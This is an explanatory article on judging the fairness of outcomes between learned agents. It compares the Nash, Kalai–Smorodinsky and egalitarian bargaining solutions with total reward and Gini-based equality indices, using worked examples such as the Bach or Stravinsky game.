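# Scoring outcomes between learned agents against the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian bargaining solutions

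## What a fairness score for multi-agent outcomes is for

Cooperative bargaining theory is the branch of game theory about how two or more parties should divide a gain they can produce only together. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) considers two individuals who can help each other in several ways and must settle on one. Theorists have proposed several rules for making this choice. The best known are the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, each of which picks one division as the fair one.

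In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error, each from its own numerical reward, and these rewards often partly conflict. Agents built on language models face similar conflicts when they negotiate and share resources. Once the agents' behavior toward one another has settled, an evaluator can add up their gains, but the total does not show how those gains were divided. A fairness score compares the outcome the agents reached with the division that a bargaining solution selects.

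### A game with two ways to cooperate

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, describe the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game. Two agents each choose B or S without seeing the other's choice. If both choose B, the first agent gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Each matching choice is a convention, a way of coordinating that works only if both agents follow it. Neither agent can do better by switching alone, so both conventions would pass a test of whether the agents cooperate. But the first agent earns twice as much under B as under S, and the second earns half as much.

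A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and a joint policy consists of one policy for each agent. An agent's payoff is its expected return from a joint policy, in the units of its own reward function. "Both choose B" is a joint policy with payoffs (4, 1). In another joint policy, both agents see the toss of a fair coin and choose B on heads and S on tails. Its payoffs are (3, 1.5), the average of the two conventions' payoffs. Agents who play many rounds can get the same average by alternating between the conventions. With a biased coin, the agents can reach any point on the straight line between (4, 1) and (2, 2), and by mismatching some of the time they can reach points below it. The payoff set contains every payoff combination that some admissible joint policy yields, so it is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 2).

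The meaning of "admissible" affects which payoffs the agents can reach. If each agent tosses a private coin instead of watching a shared one, they mismatch half the time and their payoffs fall to (1.5, 0.75). Any private randomising leaves both agents worse off than they would be under one of the two plain conventions, so without a shared signal the payoff set excludes the whole middle of the line. The evaluator therefore has to decide which devices the agents may use before asking how well they could have done.

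The line from (2, 2) to (4, 1) is the Pareto frontier, the outcomes at which no agent can gain without another losing. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that learning algorithms for agents with mixed interests should converge to such an outcome where a stable one exists. He recommends this criterion partly because it is a weak requirement. In this game it rules out mismatches and private coins, but it doesn't determine the choice between B, S and every shared coin in between, which is where the agents' interests conflict.

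The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the agents are assumed to get if they fail to cooperate, here (0, 0). An agent's gain is its payoff minus its disagreement payoff. Its ideal payoff is the most it could get while every other agent still gets at least its disagreement payoff. The ideal payoffs are 4 for the first agent and 2 for the second, so under B the first agent gets its full ideal payoff and the second gets half of its own.

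### Total reward and equality indices

Most evaluators use neither quantity. The usual measures go back at least to Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, who trained agents to gather apples that grow back more slowly the fewer remain nearby. They held that no single number can track a group with mixed incentives, and proposed four. Two of these concern the division of reward. The first is total reward, which they call the utilitarian measure and take per time step. The second is an equality index, one minus the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes. With N agents whose returns are R₁ to R_N, it is

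E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

The sum in the numerator runs over all pairs of agents and adds up the differences in their returns; the denominator scales it by what the group earned. Applied to the expected returns of the Bach or Stravinsky game, the two measures give these values:

| Joint policy | Payoffs | Total reward | Equality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | (4, 1) | 5 | 0.70 |
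| Both choose S | (2, 2) | 4 | 1.00 |
| Shared fair coin | (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 0.83 |
| Two private coins | (1.5, 0.75) | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Always mismatch | (0, 0) | 0 | undefined |

Total reward is highest under B, equality is highest under S, and the shared coin lies between them on both measures. An evaluator who reports both numbers describes the three outcomes accurately but still has no ranking of them, because each increase in total reward comes with a decrease in equality.

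Total reward is also flawed because it adds different agents' rewards as if they were measured in the same unit. If a developer doubles every reward of the second agent, the same behaviour is still best for that agent. But B now gives (4, 2) and S gives (2, 4). Both totals are 6, so B no longer has the higher total, and S no longer gives the agents equal rewards.

The gathering experiment shows how much total reward can leave out. Late in training, the agents' total reward recovered from a collapse and slightly passed its starting level. Over the same period, they were learning to knock one another out of the game more and more often with a "time-out beam", which kept the number of harvesters down and let the apples recover. In another run, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, and that agent held a territory and out-earned the others. The equality index detects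 this kind of inequality, which is why it is still used. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists the Gini coefficient as the common measure of inequality in mixed-motive work, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still pairs it with total reward in two standard test environments, Cleanup and Harvest.

The trouble with the index is what it leaves out. Two private coins score 0.83, the same as the shared coin, although they cost both agents half their payoff: the index depends only on proportions, and waste that falls on everyone in proportion does not move it. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, met an extreme case. They simulated people who pay into local resource pools, and found that when each pool divided its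 contents equally, cooperation collapsed and average resources fell to nearly zero. On three of their four kinds of network the Gini coefficient fell to nearly zero as well, which an unwary reader would take for perfect fairness. Everyone was equally poor. (They also add a small constant to the denominator, since at zero resources the coefficient has no value at all.)

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), a test in which language-model agents harvest a shared resource, partly fixes this problem by measuring efficiency against the most the group could have harvested. But it sets no such maximum for each agent, and its Gini coefficient still ignores what each agent would have had without the others. If the first agent in the Bach or Stravinsky game could earn 2 by staying at home, it would gain nothing from convention S, yet the equality index for S would still be a perfect 1.

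When one agent takes everything, the formula above gives an equality of 1/N, not the intended 0, although *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* interprets 0 as that outcome. With two agents the lowest score is therefore 0.5, so a score of 0.70 is much closer to the bottom of the range than it looks.

Both measures have the advantage of needing only the logged returns. An evaluator can compute them for any environment in seconds, without deciding what the agents could have achieved or what they would have received if they had failed to agree.

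### What a bargaining solution adds

A bargaining solution requires those decisions and then gives a reference point, a payoff combination against which to score the observed one. It derives that point from the payoff set, the disagreement point and a short list of stated requirements, such as that the outcome lie on the Pareto frontier and that it not depend on how the agents are labelled. A critic who disagrees with the score can then say which requirement to drop.

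The Nash solution maximises the product of the agents' gains. The conventions B and S tie, with products of 4 × 1 = 4 and 2 × 2 = 4. The shared fair coin gives 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, and no other bias gives more. If the developer doubles the second agent's rewards, the products become 8, 8 and 9, so the fair coin still gives the largest. If the first agent can earn 2 at home, its gain falls by 2 whatever the coin's bias, and B gives the largest product. This reference point therefore depends on what each agent could fall back on, but not on the units of its rewards.

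The product of gains is a welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes by giving each combination of payoffs a single number. Stastny and colleagues use the game to show that reasonable welfare functions can favour different outcomes. The sum of payoffs is highest at B. The smaller of the two payoffs is highest at S, which is also the egalitarian solution, the highest outcome with equal gains. The product is highest at the fair coin, which is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution here because it gives each agent three quarters of its maximum possible gain (3 out of 4 and 1.5 out of 2). Maximising the sum is not usually counted among the bargaining solutions because, as Baumann explains, it can leave an agent with less than it would have had on its own. If the second agent could get 1.5 without cooperating, B would still have the highest total but would leave that agent worse off than if it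 had not cooperated.

A bargaining solution does not remove the need for judgement. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes choosing among solutions as choosing an axiom rather than an optimiser, and Baumann warns that two agents may fail to cooperate because one regards the Nash solution as fair and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The scores still do more than restate the evaluator's taste, because the standards agree about some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues consider a game with two stable outcomes on the frontier, worth (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second has a lower sum, minimum and product, and they argue that no welfare function that treats the agents impartially would favour it. In the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, where the conventions are worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives each agent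 2.5 on average, and no outcome has a higher sum, minimum or product. The solutions disagree only in games with a real asymmetry, and even there only over part of the frontier.

### Judging an outcome and training for it

A welfare function can be used to evaluate outcomes or as a training objective. Stastny and colleagues use theirs for both, training agents to maximise a chosen welfare function and then measuring how well agents with different choices cooperate. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) treats bargaining solutions only as objectives for a learning system. In *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026) find a similar emphasis on objectives in a neighbouring field, where an algorithm searches for solutions acceptable to several parties with several aims each. Researchers in that field mostly build fairness into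 the search but evaluate the results with averages, which can improve while one party loses heavily. Zhao and colleagues propose a score based on the Nash product that can be applied to solutions from any algorithm.

A high score means something different in each use. When developers train agents to maximise the product of gains and an evaluator scores them by the same product, a high score chiefly shows that the training worked. When the agents learned from their own rewards alone, it describes how they came to treat one another. The planner of Oin and colleagues, a learned program that decides how to share out the pools, is a middle case. Its reward was the population's average resources. On one kind of network it brought cooperation close to 1 with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3, against roughly 0.65 when pools were divided in proportion to contributions. The Gini coefficient is informative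 here because the planner was not directly rewarded for equality.

Scoring an outcome for fairness also means taking what Baumann calls the planner's perspective, that of someone outside the game who cares about everyone in it. An agent that gets 4 under B has no reason of its own to prefer the fair coin, and a low score is not evidence that the agent learned its task badly.

### The steps of an evaluation

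The work of scoring an outcome runs in a fixed order, because each step needs the results of the ones before it.

1. Fix the payoffs: whose returns count, over what span of time, and in what units. For Bach or Stravinsky the payoff matrix settles this.
2. Fix the disagreement point. Garrido-Merchán observes that designers have to specify this fallback and usually leave it implicit. Here it is (0, 0), the payoffs of a mismatch.
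3. Find the payoff set, which means deciding what the agents may do together and then computing or estimating what it would earn them. With a shared coin, it is the triangle.
4. Compute the reference points: (3, 1.5) for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, (2, 2) for the egalitarian.
5. Score the observed outcome. A pair that always chooses B reaches a product of 4 out of a possible 4.5, or 89 per cent, while its smaller gain is 1 out of a possible 2, or 50 per cent.
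6. Interpret the scores together. The pair with private coins gets 25 per cent on the product and 38 per cent on the smaller gain. Its agents are wasting payoffs that both of them could have had. The pair at B wastes nothing, and its 50 per cent reflects a division that one standard of fairness tolerates much better than the other.

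## The three solutions and how they disagree

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions pick the same outcome in the Bach or Stravinsky game, so a different example is needed to separate them. Suppose two agents can reach (0, 5), (4, 4), (10, 0) or any mixture of the three by a shared lottery, and get (0, 0) if they fail to cooperate. They can also waste payoff, so the payoff set is the whole region with corners at these four points. Its Pareto frontier has two straight edges. For each unit that agent 2 gives up, agent 1 gains four units between (0, 5) and (4, 4), but only one and a half between (4, 4) and (10, 0).

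### Four outcomes from one payoff set

Write xᵢ for agent i's payoff, dᵢ for its disagreement payoff and aᵢ for its ideal payoff. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the formulas. Each solution looks only at outcomes that leave no agent below its disagreement payoff, and among these it picks the one that maximises:

- for Nash, the product (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂);
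- for Kalai–Smorodinsky, the smaller of the two fractions (x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) and (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂);
- for the egalitarian solution, the smaller of the two gains x₁ − d₁ and x₂ − d₂.

With more agents, the Nash product and the egalitarian minimum include every agent's gain. The disagreement payoffs here are zero, so each agent's gain equals its payoff.

On the edge from (4, 4) to (10, 0), agent 2's payoff is (20 − 2x₁)/3. The product x₁(20 − 2x₁)/3 is largest at x₁ = 5, which gives the Nash solution (5, 3.33). Along the other edge, the product rises all the way to (4, 4), so no point there is better. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of their ideal payoffs, which are 10 and 5, so agent 2 gets half of what agent 1 gets. The highest such outcome is (5.71, 2.86), or 57 per cent of each ideal payoff. The egalitarian solution is the corner (4, 4). The utilitarian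 outcome, which maximises the sum, is (10, 0).

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Smaller gain | Share of ideal payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (4, 4) | 8 | 16 | 4 | 40% and 80% |
| Nash | (5, 3.33) | 8.33 | 16.67 | 3.33 | 50% and 67% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (5.71, 2.86) | 8.57 | 16.33 | 2.86 | 57% and 57% |
| Utilitarian | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% and 0% |

The agents can reach the Nash solution by playing (10, 0) one time in six and (4, 4) otherwise, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by playing (10, 0) two times in seven and (4, 4) otherwise. Each step down the table raises agent 1's payoff and lowers agent 2's.

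That order holds for this payoff set but not in general, as Nash's own example shows. Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money, and each object has a stated value to each of them. At the Nash solution Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If they may also draw lots over an object, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (11.2, 5.3) and the egalitarian solution is (6.75, 6.75). Jack, who gains less than Bill at the Nash solution, does better under Kalai–Smorodinsky than under Nash, whereas agent 2 above does worse. The three solutions differ only over the knife. Jack always gives it up under Nash, but keeps it with a probability of about 14 per cent under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 87.5 per cent under the egalitarian solution.

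### Nash's requirements

Nash derived the product rule from axioms, which are requirements that a rule should meet on every payoff set. He proved that only this rule meets them all.

*Pareto optimality* requires the chosen outcome to lie on the Pareto frontier. Nash argued that each bargainer wants as much as possible from the deal, so the two would not settle for an outcome that both could improve on.

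*Symmetry* requires equal payoffs whenever swapping the agents leaves the payoff set and the disagreement point unchanged. Nash took it to express equal bargaining skill. An evaluator would more naturally read it as impartiality, meaning that the solution should treat the agents alike when the problem gives no basis for distinguishing them.

*Scale invariance* requires that changing the unit or zero point of one agent's payoff affect only the numbers that describe the outcome, not the outcome itself. In Nash's theory, a payoff function records only how a person ranks lotteries, and multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant does not change that ranking. This is why Nash called the figures in the barter example arbitrary.

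*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that if the rule chooses an outcome from a payoff set, it also chooses that outcome from any smaller set inside it that still contains the outcome. Nash argued that two people who regard a bargain as fair should be willing to promise not to pursue certain other options, which would leave them with fewer options but the same fair bargain.

The payoff set above can illustrate the short proof that these four requirements lead to the product. Scale invariance allows us to divide agent 1's payoffs by 5 and agent 2's by 3.33. This moves the Nash solution to (1, 1) and the three outer corners to (0, 1.5), (0.8, 1.2) and (2, 0). No point in the rescaled set has payoffs that sum to more than 2, so the set fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1) from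 it. That point remains when we remove the part of the triangle that the agents cannot reach, so by independence it is also the choice from the rescaled set. Undoing the rescaling gives (5, 3.33).

Symmetry is the easiest of these requirements to relax. Without it, the rule can raise each agent's gain to a power that represents its bargaining strength. If agent 1's power is twice agent 2's, the outcome moves to (6.67, 2.22). An evaluator who uses such weights has to justify them, and with learned agents there is seldom a reason to choose any particular weights.

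Models of the bargaining process also support the Nash solution. Suppose that two agents take turns proposing how to divide one unit, and that each rejection multiplies the value of any later division by δ, a number below one. Garrido-Merchán calculates that the agent who proposes first gets 1/(1 + δ), which is two thirds when δ is 0.5 and 0.5025 when δ is 0.99. As the agents become more patient, meaning that δ approaches one, the result approaches the Nash solution. Kıbrıs reports that this holds for bargaining problems generally. This is a reason to think that rational bargainers would reach the Nash solution, not that they ought to, and it depends on the protocol. Kıbrıs also mentions a game that Moulin designed in 1984, whose equilibrium is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

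### The monotonicity objection

The sliver in Nash's proof lies at the end of the frontier where agent 2 does best. Agent 2 could get as much as 6.67 in the whole triangle, but can get at most 5 in the actual set. The Nash solution is the same in both cases, though one may doubt that agent 2's lost opportunities are irrelevant.

According to the survey chapter *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a fixed number of agents* (2010), the Nash solution's central role was first seriously challenged in the mid-1970s. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, attacked independence with an example. The disagreement point is (0, 0), and the payoff set has corners (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0). This set is symmetric, and its Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). The set then grows until its corners are (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). For any positive payoff to agent 1,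 agent 2 can now get more than before. If agent 1 gets 0.75, the most agent 2 can get rises from 0.75 to 0.775, and if agent 1 gets its maximum of 1, it rises from 0 to 0.7. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so the improvement in agent 2's opportunities lowers its payoff from 0.75 to 0.7.

Kalai and Smorodinsky therefore replaced independence with *individual monotonicity*. If the payoff set grows while the ideal payoffs of all the other agents stay the same, the remaining agent must not lose. For two agents, again only one rule satisfies this axiom together with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, and it gives both agents the same fraction of their ideal gains. In the example, both ideal payoffs stay at 1, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (0.77, 0.77), so both agents benefit.

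Kıbrıs's proof starts from a smaller set and enlarges it, whereas Nash's starts from a larger set and shrinks it. In the earlier set with corners (0, 5), (4, 4) and (10, 0), the ideal payoffs are 10 and 5. Dividing each agent's payoffs by its ideal payoff moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to (0.57, 0.57). The rescaled set contains a smaller, symmetric set with outer corners (0, 1), (0.57, 0.57) and (1, 0), from which symmetry and Pareto optimality select (0.57, 0.57). Enlarging this smaller set to the full rescaled set leaves the ideal payoffs unchanged, so neither agent may lose. Neither can gain without the other losing, because the point is already on the frontier of the full set, so the solution stays at (0.57, 0.57). This argument uses only a weaker axiom, *restricted monotonicity*, by which no agent may lose when the set grows and all ideal payoffs stay the same. Kıbrıs credits that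 observation to Roth.

Monotonicity has an obvious appeal for anyone who compares environments. If a developer gives agent 2 a new skill that hurts nobody, it would be odd for the standard of fairness to entitle agent 2 to less than before. Defenders of the Nash solution can answer that this example leaves out what agent 1 gains. Moving from (0.77, 0.77) to (1, 0.7) raises agent 1's payoff by 30 per cent and lowers agent 2's by only 9 per cent. At the Nash solution, the percentage changes in the agents' gains from any move away add up to zero or less, a property economists and engineers call proportional fairness. On this view, agent 2 received more before because agent 1 could gain little from a concession, and it receives less now because agent 1 can gain more.

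The drawback of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution's monotonicity is that the solution depends on outcomes that nobody proposes to choose. In the set with corners (0, 5), (4, 4) and (10, 0), ruling out every outcome that gives agent 1 more than 6 leaves the original solution, (5.71, 2.86), available. But it lowers agent 1's ideal payoff from 10 to 6, which moves the solution to (4.44, 3.70). The Nash and egalitarian solutions do not change. An evaluator who is unsure whether agent 1 could get 10 or only 6 is therefore unsure about the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution but not about the other two.

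The same example also shows a limit of individual monotonicity. Removing the cap on agent 1 enlarges the payoff set, but agent 2's payoff falls from 3.70 to 2.86. Individual monotonicity permits this because agent 1's ideal payoff has risen. *Strong monotonicity* forbids it, since it requires that no agent lose when the payoff set grows in any way.

### Equal gains

Strong monotonicity is the axiom that singles out the egalitarian solution. Kalai published the result in 1977. In Kıbrıs's version for two agents, the egalitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, a weak version of Pareto optimality, and invariance to adding a constant to an agent's payoffs. The solution satisfies strong monotonicity because it selects the highest point with equal gains. When the payoff set grows, that point can only move up the same line, so neither agent's payoff falls.

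Kalai's second argument concerns agreements reached in stages. Suppose two agents first bargain over a small part of what they could achieve, then treat the result as the disagreement point for the rest. Under the egalitarian solution, they end up where they would have if they had bargained over everything at once, because their gains are equal at each stage. Under the other two solutions, the final result can change. For example, take the set with corners (0, 5), (4, 4) and (10, 0), and let the agents first settle on (1, 1), which all three solutions select from the smaller triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If they then bargain over the whole set from there, the egalitarian solution remains (4, 4), but the Nash solution shifts from (5, 3.33) to (4.75, 3.50) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from (5.71, 2.86) to (5.29, 3.14). Agents that build up cooperation in stages could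 therefore follow the Nash rule at each stage and still miss the Nash solution of the whole problem.

The egalitarian solution is not scale invariant. As Kıbrıs notes, a rule that equates gains treats payoffs as comparable between agents, so a payoff function must represent more than preferences. That may be acceptable when both agents' rewards are sums of money for people in similar circumstances. But "equal gains" has no clear meaning if a developer chose one agent's reward scale to keep training stable.

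The egalitarian solution can also waste payoff. Suppose the agents can reach (2, 1) and everything below it. The highest outcome with equal gains is (1, 1), although agent 1 could gain another unit without reducing agent 2's payoff. This outcome is still weakly Pareto optimal, because no available outcome is better for *both* agents. The problem doesn't arise when raising one agent's payoff anywhere along the frontier lowers the other's, as in the running example.

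For two agents, a convex payoff set and free disposal of payoff, the axioms sort the solutions as follows.

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | yes | yes | weak form only |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | no | yes |
| Individual monotonicity | no | yes | yes |
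| Strong monotonicity | no | no | yes |

Where two summaries written for machine-learning readers differ from this table, the summaries are wrong. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is scale invariant, although Garrido-Merchán lists it as not, because rescaling an agent's payoffs doesn't change the fraction of its greatest possible gain that it receives. Stastny and colleagues say the solution satisfies a monotonicity axiom under which no agent may lose when payoffs increase, but the capped example above is a counterexample.

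No rule could have a "yes" in every row. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* defines standard solutions as those that satisfy the uncontroversial axioms, and states that Nash's is the only standard solution with independence and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one with monotonicity. The egalitarian solution can have both only because it drops scale invariance. So an evaluator has to choose between independence and monotonicity unless they can compare the agents' reward units.

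### When the solutions coincide and how far they can part

On every symmetric payoff set with a symmetric disagreement point, the three solutions agree and no outcome has a larger sum of payoffs, as in the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. If the set becomes symmetric only after rescaling, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still coincide, because both are scale invariant. This is why they coincide in the asymmetric version, where dividing the first agent's payoffs by 4 and the second's by 2 turns the two conventions into (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which mirror each other.

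The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions coincide when the agents' greatest possible gains are equal, because equal fractions of those gains are then equal amounts. Kıbrıs and Garrido-Merchán both use a case of this kind, in which two agents divide one unit of a good. Agent 1's payoff is its share, and agent 2's payoff is the square root of its share, so agent 2 benefits most from the first bits it receives. Either agent would get a payoff of 1 by taking everything. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give both agents a payoff of 0.62, which requires giving agent 2 38 per cent of the good. The Nash solution gives agent 2 only a third. If both payoffs were equal to the shares, all three solutions would divide the good in half. The curvature of agent 2's reward function reduces its share under all three rules, because a small share already gives it a high payoff. The reduction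 is largest under Nash, because the product of the payoffs grows faster when the rest goes to agent 1.

The two scale-invariant solutions, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, both give each of n agents at least 1/n of its greatest possible gain when the payoff set is convex. For Kalai–Smorodinsky, consider a lottery that picks one agent at random and gives it its ideal payoff. Each agent's expected gain is at least 1/n of its greatest gain, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution maximises the lowest such fraction, so it does at least as well. The Nash solution is proportionally fair, meaning that if the agents move from it to any other feasible outcome, the percentage changes in their gains cannot add up to more than zero. In a move to agent i's ideal outcome, the other n − 1 agents lose at most 100 per cent each, so agent i's gain rises by at most (n − 1) × 100 per cent. Its ideal gain is therefore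 at most n times its gain under the Nash solution.

The egalitarian solution does not guarantee each agent half of its ideal payoff. In the running example, half of the ideal payoffs is (5, 2.5). The Nash solution gives agent 1 exactly 5 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution exceeds both figures, but the egalitarian solution gives agent 1 only 4. The shortfall can be arbitrarily large. If the frontier is a straight line from (M, 0) to (0, 1) for some large M, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both (M/2, 1/2), while the egalitarian solution gives each agent M/(M + 1), which is less than 1 for any M. When M is 100, agent 1 receives about 1 per cent of its ideal payoff under the egalitarian solution.

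The guarantee also limits how far apart the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can be. With two agents, both solutions give each agent between half and all of its greatest gain, so neither can give an agent more than twice what the other does. They can still differ noticeably. If the payoff set has corners (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 0), the Nash solution is (1, 0.5) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (0.67, 0.67). The guarantee and the factor-of-two limit both require a shared lottery, because without one the payoff set may not be convex.

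### What fairness costs in total payoff

An evaluator who reports that agents fell short of the largest total may want to know how much of the shortfall a fair division would have required anyway. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define this price as the fraction of the largest possible sum that a fair outcome gives up. They study proportional fairness, which is the Nash solution with disagreement payoffs of zero, and max-min fairness, which is the egalitarian solution with the same disagreement payoffs and with any waste removed. For n agents whose greatest achievable payoffs are all equal, and a convex and bounded payoff set, the price is at most

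1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness, and

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

| Number of agents | Nash solution, at most | Egalitarian solution, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

The egalitarian column also applies to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because the agents' greatest payoffs are equal. The set in the previous subsection with corners (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 0) attains the bound for two agents. Its largest sum is 1.5, and the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both have a sum of 1.33, a loss of one ninth.

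These are worst cases, and on a symmetric set the loss is zero. The bound for the Nash solution is also slightly too high for most numbers of agents. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) notes that its verification covered only values of n that are perfect squares. That excludes two agents, for which a direct calculation gives a true worst case of 6.7 per cent, on a set with corners (0, 1), (1, 0.27) and (1, 0). An earlier version of that work, *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024), reports exact bounds for every n and for agents with unequal greatest payoffs.

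The limits for two agents depend on the assumption that both have the same greatest payoff. In the running example, where the greatest payoffs are 10 and 5, the egalitarian solution loses 20 per cent of the largest sum, Nash 17 per cent and Kalai–Smorodinsky 14 per cent, all above those limits. The assumption holds if each agent's payoff is measured as a fraction of its ideal. The outcome (4, 4) then has the largest sum, and the loss falls to 3 per cent for Nash and 5 per cent for Kalai–Smorodinsky. On the frontier from (M, 0) to (0, 1), as M grows, the loss approaches half of the largest sum for the Nash solution and all of it for the egalitarian solution. A large price of fairness between two agents is thus a sign of unequal reward scales, and an evaluator needs to justify those scales before treating it as a real conflict between fairness and efficiency.

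### Three or more agents

Thomson and Lensberg, in a book about bargaining among a variable number of agents, confirm the pre-eminence of the same three solutions. But with more than two agents, the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky formulas can waste some of the available payoff. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 share one unit between them, and that agent 3 can have a unit of its own at no cost to them. The egalitarian solution requires equal gains, and agents 1 and 2 cannot both get more than 0.5, so it is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Each agent's ideal payoff is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same. Both solutions waste half of agent 3's unit. The Nash solution is (0.5, 0.5, 1), because the product of the gains keeps rising until agent 3 has its whole unit.

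The egalitarian formula has no unique answer here when written as "maximise the smallest gain", because every outcome from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5, 1) has the same smallest gain. An optimiser may return any of them, so two evaluators who run the same formula can get different reference points for agent 3.

The usual repair is to maximise the smallest gain, then, among the outcomes that achieve this, to maximise the second smallest, and so on. Theorists call this ordering lexicographic. It repairs the egalitarian solution when applied to gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when applied to each agent's gain as a fraction of its greatest possible gain. In the example both repaired solutions are (0.5, 0.5, 1), and in general neither wastes any possible gain.

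The repair destroys the monotonicity that was the reason for preferring these solutions. *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* (Roth, 1979) showed that this is unavoidable. With more than two agents, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is not always Pareto optimal, and no Pareto-optimal solution can have the other properties that define it for two.

To see why, suppose the payoff set in the example grows to include every outcome in which each agent gets at most 1 and the total is at most 2. The new set contains the original, and all three ideal payoffs are still 1. In the original set, a Pareto-optimal rule has to give agent 3 its full unit, because doing so doesn't reduce what the other two can get. In the larger set the three agents are interchangeable, so a symmetric and Pareto-optimal rule gives each of them 2/3. Agent 3 loses a third of its payoff even though the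 set grew and no ideal payoff changed, which violates restricted monotonicity.

Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar (2015), in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions*, proved that with three or more agents no rule, symmetric or not, combines full Pareto optimality with restricted monotonicity. In the example above, payoffs in the larger set add up to at most 2, so any rule must leave some agent with 2/3 or less. If that agent had the free unit in the original set, it loses when the set grows. With more than two agents, an evaluator must therefore accept either a reference point that wastes some payoff or a rule that can leave an agent worse off when the payoff set grows. Waste seems worse for scoring. Agents that reach (0.5, 0.5, 1) have done nothing wrong, but a score based on distance from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would penalize them for agent 3's extra half unit, which took nothing from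 the others.

Groups of three also raise the question of what some of the agents could achieve without the rest, which does not come up between two. The three solutions do not account for this. They use only the payoff set of the whole group and one disagreement payoff per agent, so, as Kıbrıs notes, two problems that share these data get the same answer however else they differ.

Garrido-Merchán's glove market shows that the bargaining solutions can miss what smaller groups of agents could earn on their own. Agents 1 and 2 each hold a left glove, agent 3 holds a right glove, and a matched pair is worth one unit, which its owners can divide as they like. No agent can earn anything alone, so the disagreement point is (0, 0, 0), and the three together can earn one unit. The bargaining problem is therefore symmetric, and all the solutions give each agent a third. But agent 3 and either of the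 other agents could leave the third agent out and share the whole unit, instead of the two thirds they get between them under the equal division. The only division that no pair can improve on by leaving is (0, 0, 1), because the left gloves are interchangeable and there is only one right glove.

The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by itself. It describes stability and is not obviously a better standard of fairness, since few people would call (0, 0, 1) fair to the holders of the left gloves. The core can also be empty. If any two of three agents can secure one unit and no agent can secure anything alone, every division leaves some pair with less than it could get by itself. The bargaining solutions still give each agent a third, with no indication that such an agreement would be unstable.

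Garrido-Merchán also describes a case with no conflict, in which a warehouse team earns 36 together. Alone, its members would earn 10, 10 and 4. The first two would earn 26 as a pair, and either of them would earn 16 with the third. All three bargaining solutions split the surplus of 12 equally, which gives (14, 14, 8), and every pair gets more than it could earn on its own. Confirming this took a separate check against each pair's earnings, and with n agents the number of groups to check grows as 2ⁿ.

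## Choosing the payoffs and the disagreement point

In the examples so far, the payoffs and disagreement point were given. With learned agents, the evaluator has to choose both, and either choice can determine which agent an outcome seems to favour.

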